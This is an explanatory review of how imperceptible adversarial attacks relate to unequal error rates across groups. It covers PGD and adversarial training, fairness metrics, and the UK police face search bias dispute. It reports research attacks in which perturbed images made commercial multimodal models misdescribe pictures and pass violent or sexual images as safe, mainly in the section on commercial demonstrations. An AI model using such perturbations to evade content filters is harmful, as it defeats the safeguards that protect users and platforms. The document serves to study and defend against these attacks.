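# Imperceptible adversarial attacks and bias against underrepresented groups in deployed AI systems: how the two problems relate

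## Background: classifiers, small perturbations and group error rates

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "car", or a loan application "approve" or "refuse". Developers build most classifiers by machine learning, which means fitting the program's internal numbers to a large collection of past examples. With many of these classifiers, a change to the input too small for anyone to notice can often cause a wrong answer. Many also make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, sometimes because few of the training examples came from those groups.

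For a long time, security researchers studied small perturbations and fairness researchers studied unequal error rates between groups. But the same model can have both problems, and fixing one changes the model. Whether that change reduces or worsens the other problem depends a good deal on what a study means by "robust" and "fair", so the definitions come first.

### A score and a cut-off

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income (x₁) and existing debt (x₂), each measured in standard deviations from the average applicant:

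score = 600 + 40x₁ − 30x₂

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 620, which is the threshold. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes commercial credit scores in the same way, with a higher score meaning a better chance of repayment and a threshold turning the score into a decision. A lender who raises the threshold refuses more people who would default, and also more who would repay.

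Subtracting the threshold gives f(x) = 40x₁ − 30x₂ − 20, and the lender approves when f(x) is zero or more. The inputs at which f(x) = 0 make up the decision boundary, where the decision switches. Because the formula is linear and has two inputs, the boundary is a straight line. For a neural network that classifies photographs, the boundary is a complicated surface in a space with one dimension for each pixel value.

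For example, an applicant who would repay, with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, scores 626, six points above the threshold.

### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change that an attacker makes to an input to cause the model to err. Its size, measured by a norm ‖·‖, can be at most the perturbation budget ε, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single number in the input, while the ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line length of the whole change.

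The choice of norm affects the decision even in the loan example. With ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞, the attacker can change income and debt by up to 0.1 each. Lowering income and raising debt by that much reduces the score by 4 + 3 = 7 points to 619, and the lender rejects a good applicant. With ε = 0.1 under ℓ2, the squares of the two changes can sum to at most 0.01. The most damaging combination then reduces the score by only 5 points to 621, and the lender still approves the loan.

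The seven-point shift is small, but this score has only two inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that for a linear score with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the worst ℓ∞ change of size ε shifts the result by ε·m·n. The total shift grows with n even though the limit on each input stays the same. A modest colour photograph has more than 100,000 inputs. They tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Changing each pixel by a quarter of its full range raised the error to 99%. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

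A norm only approximates whether a person would notice a change. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) say that researchers use bounded changes because imperceptible similarity is hard to define in a workable way. The idea needs more care on a loan form, where some entries cannot change by a small amount. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) attacked models that predict income from census records. They let the attack alter six numerical fields, such as age and weekly hours, and held every categorical field fixed.

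### Projected gradient descent

To find a harmful perturbation, an attacker needs a measure of how wrong the model is. The loss L(θ, x, y) does this job: it is large when a model with internal numbers θ gives input x a confident answer that differs from the correct label y. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that recurs throughout this literature, raises the loss in small steps:

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget.
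2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, which shows for each input number whether raising it would raise the loss.
3. Move every input number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any number now lies more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection, Π.
5. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

As a formula, with xₜ for the input after t steps:

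xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

This is the ℓ∞ version. In the ℓ2 version, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shortens any change longer than ε to length ε.

With α = 0.04, PGD takes the loan applicant's score from 626 to 623.2 and then to 620.4. A third full step would bring the total change in each input to 0.12, so the projection cuts it back to ε = 0.10 and the score ends at 619. For a linear score, the best direction is the same everywhere, so a single step of size ε, which is Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, would give the same result. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, so several small steps usually find more damaging inputs than one large step.

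There is good evidence, but no guarantee, that PGD comes close to finding the worst input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD's reach also depends on its settings. Rivas and Frank, for instance, trained with a nominal budget of 0.3, but they note that their ten steps of 0.01 could move an input by at most 0.10.

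Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the smallest average loss on the examples as they stand. Adversarial training looks for the smallest average loss after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

minimize over θ: E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

PGD approximates the inner maximum, which is the attack, and training carries out the outer minimization by adjusting θ to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. In practice the two steps alternate, with new attacks generated against the current model in each round. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best model in the 2017 work classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack tried. This method usually lowers accuracy on unchanged inputs and requires much more computation.

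### Natural, boundary and robust error

Zhang and colleagues split the errors of an attacked model into two parts. Natural error is the share of unchanged inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that some perturbation within the budget can flip. Robust error is the sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

If 1,200 people apply to the lender and the model misclassifies 240 of them, the natural error is 20%. Another 90, including the applicant with a score of 626, get the right decision but are close enough to the threshold for the ℓ∞ attack to reverse it. The boundary error is therefore 7.5%, and the robust error, the sum of the two, is 27.5%.

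Reducing one of the two parts of robust error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into segments of width ε and the correct label alternates from one segment to the next. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can change every one of its answers, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is 50%. The example is artificial because a change within the allowed size also changes the correct answer, whereas an unnoticeable change to a photograph of a cat does not. It proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not that they must. Zhang and colleagues also developed TRADES, a training method that penalizes the two parts separately and lets the developer set the balance between them.

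### Four measures of group fairness

The 1,200 applicants are now split into two groups, A and B. Group B is underrepresented, with one in six of the applicants. All the counts are invented, and they assume we know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never learns. The last row shows group B again after the lender lowers the threshold for that group alone.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused | Total |
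|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 540 | 60 | 140 | 260 | 1,000 |
| Group B | 56 | 24 | 16 | 104 | 200 |
| Group B, lower threshold | 76 | 4 | 60 | 60 | 200 |

Zhao and Gordon (2019) set out the common measures in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Accuracy parity requires equal error rates in the two groups. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive decisions, which here are loan approvals. Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so people who would default must have the same chance of approval in both groups too.

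| Rate | Measure that compares it | Group A | Group B | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | Accuracy parity | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Approvals | Demographic parity | 68% | 36% | 68% |
| True positives | Equal opportunity, equalized odds | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| False positives | Equalized odds | 35% | 13% | 50% |

With a single threshold, the lender satisfies accuracy parity exactly but fails the other three. Most of its errors about group A are loans to people who will default, while most of its errors about group B are refusals of people who would have repaid. The lender refuses 30% of reliable applicants from group B, compared with 10% from group A.

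Lowering the threshold for group B brings demographic parity and breaks accuracy parity. It also turns the equal opportunity gap around, from 20 points in favour of group A to 5 points in favour of group B. Rivas and Frank explain why this can happen. If π is the share of a group that would repay, then

approval rate = π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate

and many pairs of rates on the right give the same total on the left. They prove that exact demographic parity is compatible with an equal opportunity gap of any size, in either direction.

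Zhao and Gordon prove that when the groups differ in π, the error rates of the two groups under demographic parity must add up to at least that difference. Here the difference is 60% − 40% = 20 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. Even a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would fail the test, because it would approve 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Hardt and colleagues also object that a lender could pass by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, which may well happen where training data on a group are scarce. One advantage of demographic parity is that anyone can check it without knowing who would have repaid.

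Researchers who connect fairness with robustness use different measures of fairness. Tran, Zhu and colleagues use accuracy parity in *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, while Rivas and Frank build their training around demographic parity. A conflict between robustness and one of these measures may not exist for the other.

### Classes and groups, and kinds of attack

A class is a label that the model can output. A group is a set of people who share a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity, which the model may never receive as an input. In the first two rows of the loan table, the groups have equal error rates but the classes do not. The lender misjudges 12% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default. Closing the gap between classes would not by itself help group B.

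Much of the literature moves between classes and demographic groups. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 left the model far worse at classifying cats than cars. They then warned that a face identification system might protect ethnic communities unequally. That worry is reasonable, but their experiment does not test it. The cats were not underrepresented either, since every class in the dataset has the same number of images. Tran and colleagues used demographic groups for their face data but substituted class labels for protected groups on two other datasets.

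Attacks differ in when they happen and in what the attacker knows. The US government's standards institute, NIST (2025), separates evasion, which changes the inputs to a trained model, from poisoning, which corrupts the training data. PGD is an evasion attack. In its usual form it is also a white-box attack, because computing the gradient requires full access to the model. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but can often still succeed by estimating the gradient from repeated queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent methods according to NIST, or by building a substitute model, attacking it and reusing the altered inputs on the target.

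### Four possible links

NIST says that fully describing the trade-offs among accuracy, robustness and fairness is an open research problem. Vulnerability to imperceptible attacks and bias against underrepresented groups could be connected in four ways.

One group may be easier to attack than another. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call this robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness*. The lender's natural error is 20% for both groups, but if 50 of its 90 reversible decisions concern group A and 40 concern group B, its robust error is 25% for group A and 40% for group B.

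Training for robustness may change the gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues saw large gaps appear between classes. In Rivas and Frank's census models, adversarial training had little effect on the gap between men and women on unchanged inputs. In the simpler model, the difference in positive decisions fell from 19.0 to 18.5 points.

Training for fairness may reduce robustness. Tran and colleagues show that, in a simple model with one input, the decision boundary that equalizes error rates across groups lies closer to the data on average, so a smaller perturbation is enough to change the model's answer.

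Finally, an attacker may try to make a classifier less fair. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) keeps the PGD formula but replaces the loss with the gap between the two groups' average scores. The attack raises scores in the favoured group and lowers them in the other. Some of these changes correct mistakes, for example when a wrongly refused member of the favoured group crosses the threshold. A lender who watched only overall accuracy could therefore miss much of the damage.

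## Imperceptible attacks on systems in use

Most research on imperceptible attacks concerns images. A digital photograph stores the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers usually state an ℓ∞ budget as a fraction of 255. Papers often call changes of 8/255, and even 16/255, imperceptible. Some researchers have tested whether people notice them.

### What people notice

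Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people a series of bird photographs and asked whether an attacker had altered each one. The participants, who had seen examples beforehand, almost always missed changes of 1/255 but spotted changes of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. A change with a small norm can therefore be visible.

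An attack can also be imperceptible and still greatly reduce a model's accuracy, at least when the attacker has full access to an undefended model. One of the ordinary neural networks in the same work correctly identified 73.7% of unchanged bird photographs, but only 0.15% under a white-box attack with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

A change that people can hardly see can also have a large norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift. If a photograph shows black print on white paper, moving the whole picture one pixel sideways turns some black pixels white. Those pixels change by 255 steps, about 32 times a budget of 8/255.

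How visible a change is depends on its pattern as well as its size. In a user study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at 40 images altered by four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255, and chose the 20 that seemed most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack but about 30% of those from two others. In a second test, participants sorted altered images from clean ones and identified 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Both rates are far below Redgrave and Czajka's 80%, but the attacks and instructions were different, and either could explain the gap.

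*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared every pixel norm and several alternative measures with people's judgements, and none matched those judgements. About half of the 27 papers it reviewed used pixel norms because earlier papers had.

Whether an attack needs to be imperceptible also depends on whether a person will see the input. A person may check a suspicious medical scan, but an automatic filter can process millions of uploads that no employee sees. Against that filter, a faintly visible change may work as well as an invisible one.

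### Visible objects, natural noise and injected images

Someone standing in front of a camera cannot set the value of each pixel in the image. Physical attacks therefore tend to use visible objects, such as stickers or printed glasses. In *Sy-FAR*, Najjar, Ronen and Sharif (2025) focus on printed eyeglasses that cause face recognition errors, and call norm-bounded imperceptible attacks impractical by comparison.

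Visible patches are easier to spot than noise-like changes. Participants in *Hide and Seek* (2022) detected 92.7% of patch-based backdoors, in which an attacker uses poisoning to make a model respond to a visible mark, and 62.0% of the noise-like changes. Patches also do not always work on commercial systems. In *SAP-DIFF* (2025), patches designed on a single face recognition model succeeded 3.5% of the time on Face++, 6% on iFLYTEK and never on Aliyun, though designing them on several models at once raised the Face++ rate considerably.

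Natural noise, such as rain on the lens or blur from a shaking hand, may alter pixel values by more than 8/255. Most of it does far less harm than an attack of the same size because nobody chooses it to cause an error.

A fraudster can also bypass the camera and feed a fabricated image or video directly into the software, for example to pass an online identity check. The image need not contain an adversarial perturbation. The face matcher may correctly match the face to the customer's, but the system fails to detect that the customer is not present.

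### From 2013 to the current models

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces the academic study of adversarial examples in neural networks to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed in 2013 that an imperceptible change could alter a network's answer. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for adversarial examples in 2014 and introduced the fast gradient sign method.

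The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 46% in 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) to about 75%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary image classifiers with 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

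| Benchmark | ℓ∞ budget | Most robust model, unchanged images | Same model, under attack | Best ordinary model, unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 model therefore has a natural error of 6.4% and a boundary error of at least 18.3%, since a stronger attack might flip more answers. Adversarial training explains only part of the gap between the robust and ordinary models, because they often have different designs. When Bunzel matched each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary one of the same design, the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unchanged images.

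These budgets allow changes that people often notice, and defences work much better against smaller changes. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained model was 83.9% accurate on unchanged images, 80.1% at a budget of 1/255 and 45.5% at 8/255. An ordinary model of the same design fell from 93.6% to 37.5% at 1/255 and to zero at 8/255.

Progress on the leaderboard seems to have slowed, as its newest model dates from 2024. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues chose four high-performing robust ImageNet models for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), and the best scored 62.3% under attack.

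Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust models also classify images as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust models confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model matched a given person's choice about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority view of the other participants matched it at least 85% of the time. The test put these two models at a disadvantage because the images were made so that they would disagree. But 17 other robust models, not used to make the images, also agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other (67.3% against 81.3%). A model can therefore resist small changes to an image and still draw its decision boundaries where people would not.

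The multimodal language models behind current chatbots, which take both images and text, are also still vulnerable. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that a model would describe a different picture. They designed the changes using freely available image models, without querying the commercial ones. With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2% for GPT-5.4 and 81.6% for Claude 4.6. A language model scored how similar the descriptions were, and any score above 0.5 counted as a success, so some successes are only partial.

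Halving the perturbation budget from 16/255 to 8/255 cut the attacks' average success rate on six of the ten models from 81.4% to 47.7%. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably protect it. On GPT-5.5, the attacks succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with a high level of reasoning.

Similar images also work through the ordinary chat websites. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, and the paper reports no success rate for them. The companies have released newer models since both sets of tests.

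### Demonstrations against commercial systems

An attacker might use such images to get banned pictures past a content filter. Nie and colleagues tested this with images showing violence, sexual content, illegal activity and shocking scenes. Again they had no access to the models' internals, and their standard budget was 16/255. GPT-5.5 recognized 76.3% of the original images as unsafe but only 9.1% of the altered ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. In one case, a model described a violent scene as people walking near a wall.

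These drops are very large, but the test was simpler than moderation on a real platform. The researchers asked each model directly whether an image was unsafe. A social network can also use other signals, such as user reports or the account's history.

In face recognition, the "attacker" is often someone who wants privacy. Several research groups have developed perturbations that people could add to their own photographs before posting them, so that a recognition service would fail to match the face. Researchers have reported success rates above 90% on models whose internals they did not use. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that many of these figures come from an unrealistic test. In most of the methods published since 2022, the recognition model receives the whole photograph or a rough box around the face. Deployed systems first locate the eyes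 and other landmarks, then rotate, scale and crop the face to a standard position.

Parlayıcı and colleagues put the same altered photographs through this more realistic process. The success rate of a standard attack with a budget of 16/255 fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. Their own stronger attack, which distributes its budget unevenly over the image, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%. Both attacks did worse on three modern recognition models that had not been used to design the perturbations, where the standard attack lost at least 90% of its effect.

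Most of the loss came from resizing the face, which blurs a finely tuned pattern. When the researchers designed the perturbation to account for the alignment step, the success rate rose by 24 to 58 percentage points on the three modern models and a commercial service. A high success rate in the laboratory can therefore overstate the threat to a deployed system, but a failed attack is not good evidence that the system is safe.

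The best-documented response from a system's maker concerns Gmail, which uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, made Magika misidentify malicious files in 90% of cases by changing just 13 bytes in each. Gmail could then send the file to a scanner not built to catch it. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, also got malware samples past the entire detection system. They had Gmail's permission and sent the files only to themselves.

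They had full access to the model, because Google had published the version Gmail was using. Google has since deployed a defended version. Even an attacker with ample resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

"Imperceptible" has little meaning for this attack, since nobody judges a file by looking at its bytes, and a program that still does its harmful work after 1,000 changes is still malware. Nasr and colleagues counted the changed bytes to measure difficulty.

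The evidence for medical imaging comes from experiments, not from attacks on hospitals. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, reports that a perturbation of 0.004 reduced accuracy to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI scans. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about 1/255 of the range. To use such an attack in a hospital, someone would also need a way to alter scans before the software received them.

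All of these success rates are averages over whole test sets, so they do not show whether some groups of people are easier to attack than others.

### Whether real attackers use them

Researchers carried out all of these demonstrations. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for criminal use of such attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

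They also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which was in daily use. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers checked a small sample of the rest by hand and found decades-old evasion techniques.

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute this to cost, since an attacker who wants to steal a password or sell fake goods will choose the cheapest method that works. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems also tend to have several defences. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, combines machine learning with other methods in successive layers, and an attacker has to get through all of them.

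Face recognition systems can be fooled by attacks that are visible but easy to carry out. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) held printed photographs of people up to a recognition system under coloured light, which needs little more than a smart light bulb. This got past the whole system, including the part meant to reject photographs, 88% of the time. Anyone nearby would notice, but many entrances have no guard. Industry respondents to the researchers' survey saw visible, easy attacks as a greater threat than imperceptible ones, and said that such simple attacks had already threatened commercial products.

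Some lists of "real-world" attacks should be read with care for the same reason. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some of these cases, academics attacked a commercial product without malice, and it is unclear who would have a malicious reason to do the same.

One good reply to this objection is that the incident record is weak evidence. If an imperceptible attack succeeds, the operator may see only an ordinary mistake, and nobody will report an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot prove their claim.

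The other is that a perturbation may sometimes be the easiest method. Writing malware that evades an advanced scanner takes a lot of work, and Nasr and colleagues argue that fooling Gmail's file identifier was easier. The attack depended on Google having published the model, but many companies build on public models. Attacking commercial chatbots is also getting easier. Nie and colleagues have released their code, and a single altered image can work on several companies' models without any trial queries.

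The objection describes the past well, but it doesn't reliably predict what attackers will do as these methods get easier. So far, almost no harm from imperceptible perturbations has been documented. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it relied on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent support. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the incident database in 2022, before the multimodal models that Nie and colleagues attacked were available.

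## Unequal error rates in systems in use

There is far more evidence of unequal error rates in working systems than of imperceptible attacks on them. In a recent example, an independent laboratory measured error rates by ethnicity, sex and age for the face search software in the UK's Police National Database. The differences it found are between groups of people, not output classes.

### The Police National Database

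Police use the search when they have a picture of someone they cannot identify, for example from CCTV or a doorbell camera. Software from the company Cognitec compares this "probe" image with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. It gives each photograph a similarity score and lists the highest-scoring ones as candidates. Police can set a threshold to exclude photographs that score below it. A trained operator looks at the candidates, and an investigating officer then reviews any match. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month.

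A false positive here puts a stranger on the list. That stranger could become a suspect, and so is usually the one at risk, rather than the person in the probe image.

The main evidence is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test the Home Office commissioned and published in December 2025. It used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets: 168 white, 111 Black and 98 Asian people, and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The test database held about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of the three main ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any candidate the system returned was wrong.

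With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the database. But without a threshold it also returns a list when the person is not in the database, so the laboratory measured the results of both kinds of search at five thresholds. In this table, "false positives" are the share of searches for an absent person that returned a stranger.

| Threshold | Right person found, all groups | False positives, white women | White men | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men |
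|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

The laboratory ran its significance tests for false positives at 0.80, where the rates for men and women combined were 0.04% for white, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black volunteers. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

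The gap between white volunteers and the other two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. White volunteers account for roughly 1,600 of the searches, so a rate of 0.04% represents about one false positive. The figure for Black women comes from 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 15%.

At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. At 0.80, these rates were all close to 99%. The 0.80 setting therefore nearly satisfies equal opportunity but fails equalized odds because of its false positives. The 0.90 setting equalizes false positives but not true positives. The compromise setting of 0.85 came fairly close to equalizing both.

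### Why a lower threshold widens the gap

Suppose police search for many people who are not in the database, and we record the score of the closest stranger each time. These scores follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 0.60 in group A and 0.68 in group B. Both curves have a standard deviation of 0.08, so they overlap a great deal. Scores for correct matches average 0.92 in both groups, with the same standard deviation.

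| Threshold | Correct matches found | False positives per 100,000 searches, group A | Group B | Group B's rate as a multiple of A's | Extra false positives in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 50% | 3 | 135 | about 40 | 132 |
| 0.84 | 84% | 135 | 2,275 | 17 | 2,140 |
| 0.76 | 98% | 2,275 | 15,866 | 7 | 13,591 |

At all three thresholds, false positives come only from the upper tail of each curve. Group B's tail is thicker, so each reduction in the threshold adds more false positives in that group than in group A. Lowering the threshold from 0.84 to 0.76 adds 2,140 false positives in group A and 13,591 in group B. The lower threshold also finds many more of the right people, so an investigator might want to use it.

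The ratio between the groups' error rates shrinks even as the number of extra errors grows. In the laboratory's test, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 also widened the gap in error rates between Black and white women from about 10 percentage points to 57, while the ratio fell from roughly 100 to 5. Saying that a system makes 100 times as many errors for one group therefore means little without the threshold and the underlying rates.

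The laboratory also estimated who would appear on the lists if the probe images had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the strangers ranked first, compared with 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, compared with 69%.

Changing the mix of probe images changed these shares considerably. The National Physical Laboratory concluded that who police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Some evidence of uneven selection comes from a different system, which lets South Wales Police officers photograph someone with a phone and check the face against a database. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, reports that ethnic minority people were 24% of the people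 officers chose to scan in 2025. They make up about 7% of the local population and 11% of arrests. The numbers are small, at 271 people in all. Even software with equal error rates would produce more false matches for a group that officers scan more often.

### The dispute over the stricter setting

The Home Office published the test results in December 2025, but Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision a month later. Its internal documents recorded that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

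That is a large loss, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the lost leads were right. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches. Real probe images are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs, so more correct matches would have scored below the new threshold. But many of the lost leads must have been strangers, because the person in the picture was not always in the database.

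The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using. The Home Office said that, at this threshold, the search finds the right person more than 99% of the time if that person is in the database. The laboratory measured this rate at 97.4% with a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0% with a threshold of 0.80. Police were therefore probably using a threshold of 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

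More recent figures also suggest a loose match setting. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, says the police inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. Of these, 74% returned at least one possible match.

The laboratory's test probably understates how often false positives occur at a given threshold, since the real database is about 100 times larger and contains many more strangers whom the software could wrongly match. A false positive need not lead to a wrongful arrest, and by November 2025 forces had reported none from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police had questioned by mistake. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design", in a statement that the technology news site DIGIT quoted. In the *Statement on the National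 Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, complained that it had only just learned of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office.

### The replacement and the inspection

In December 2025, the Home Office announced that it had bought a new algorithm that police could use at settings with no significant variation between groups. It planned to test it in operation in early 2026. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) called the algorithm "without bias" and said forces could begin introducing it in 2027.

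The earlier statement is more careful. "No significant variation" applies to particular settings, and the old software would also meet that description at some of them. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory judged the variation in false positives not statistically significant, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people. At 0.90 there were no false positives. If forces again ask for a looser threshold to get more leads, the new algorithm's results at a strict threshold will be weak evidence of its effects in use.

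The government's main defence of the current system is that officers check every match. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary examined these checks in a November 2026 report, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence. Some did too little further checking, and in a small number of cases officers relied on the results so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to flag ethnic minority people wrongly.

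Even careful checking by officers might not remove the gap, since they would have to be equally good at rejecting false matches from every group. The National Physical Laboratory did not measure this, because it tested only the software. Officers also see the pairs of faces that the software scored as most similar, which are harder to tell apart than two random faces.

### Gender Shades and speech recognition

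*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did much to raise public concern about this kind of bias. It tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The test used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. None of the three products was wrong about more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Most of this difference was not visible in the products' overall accuracy figures.

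A year later, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. The rates were higher at two companies that the first audit had left out, 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed a person's sex.

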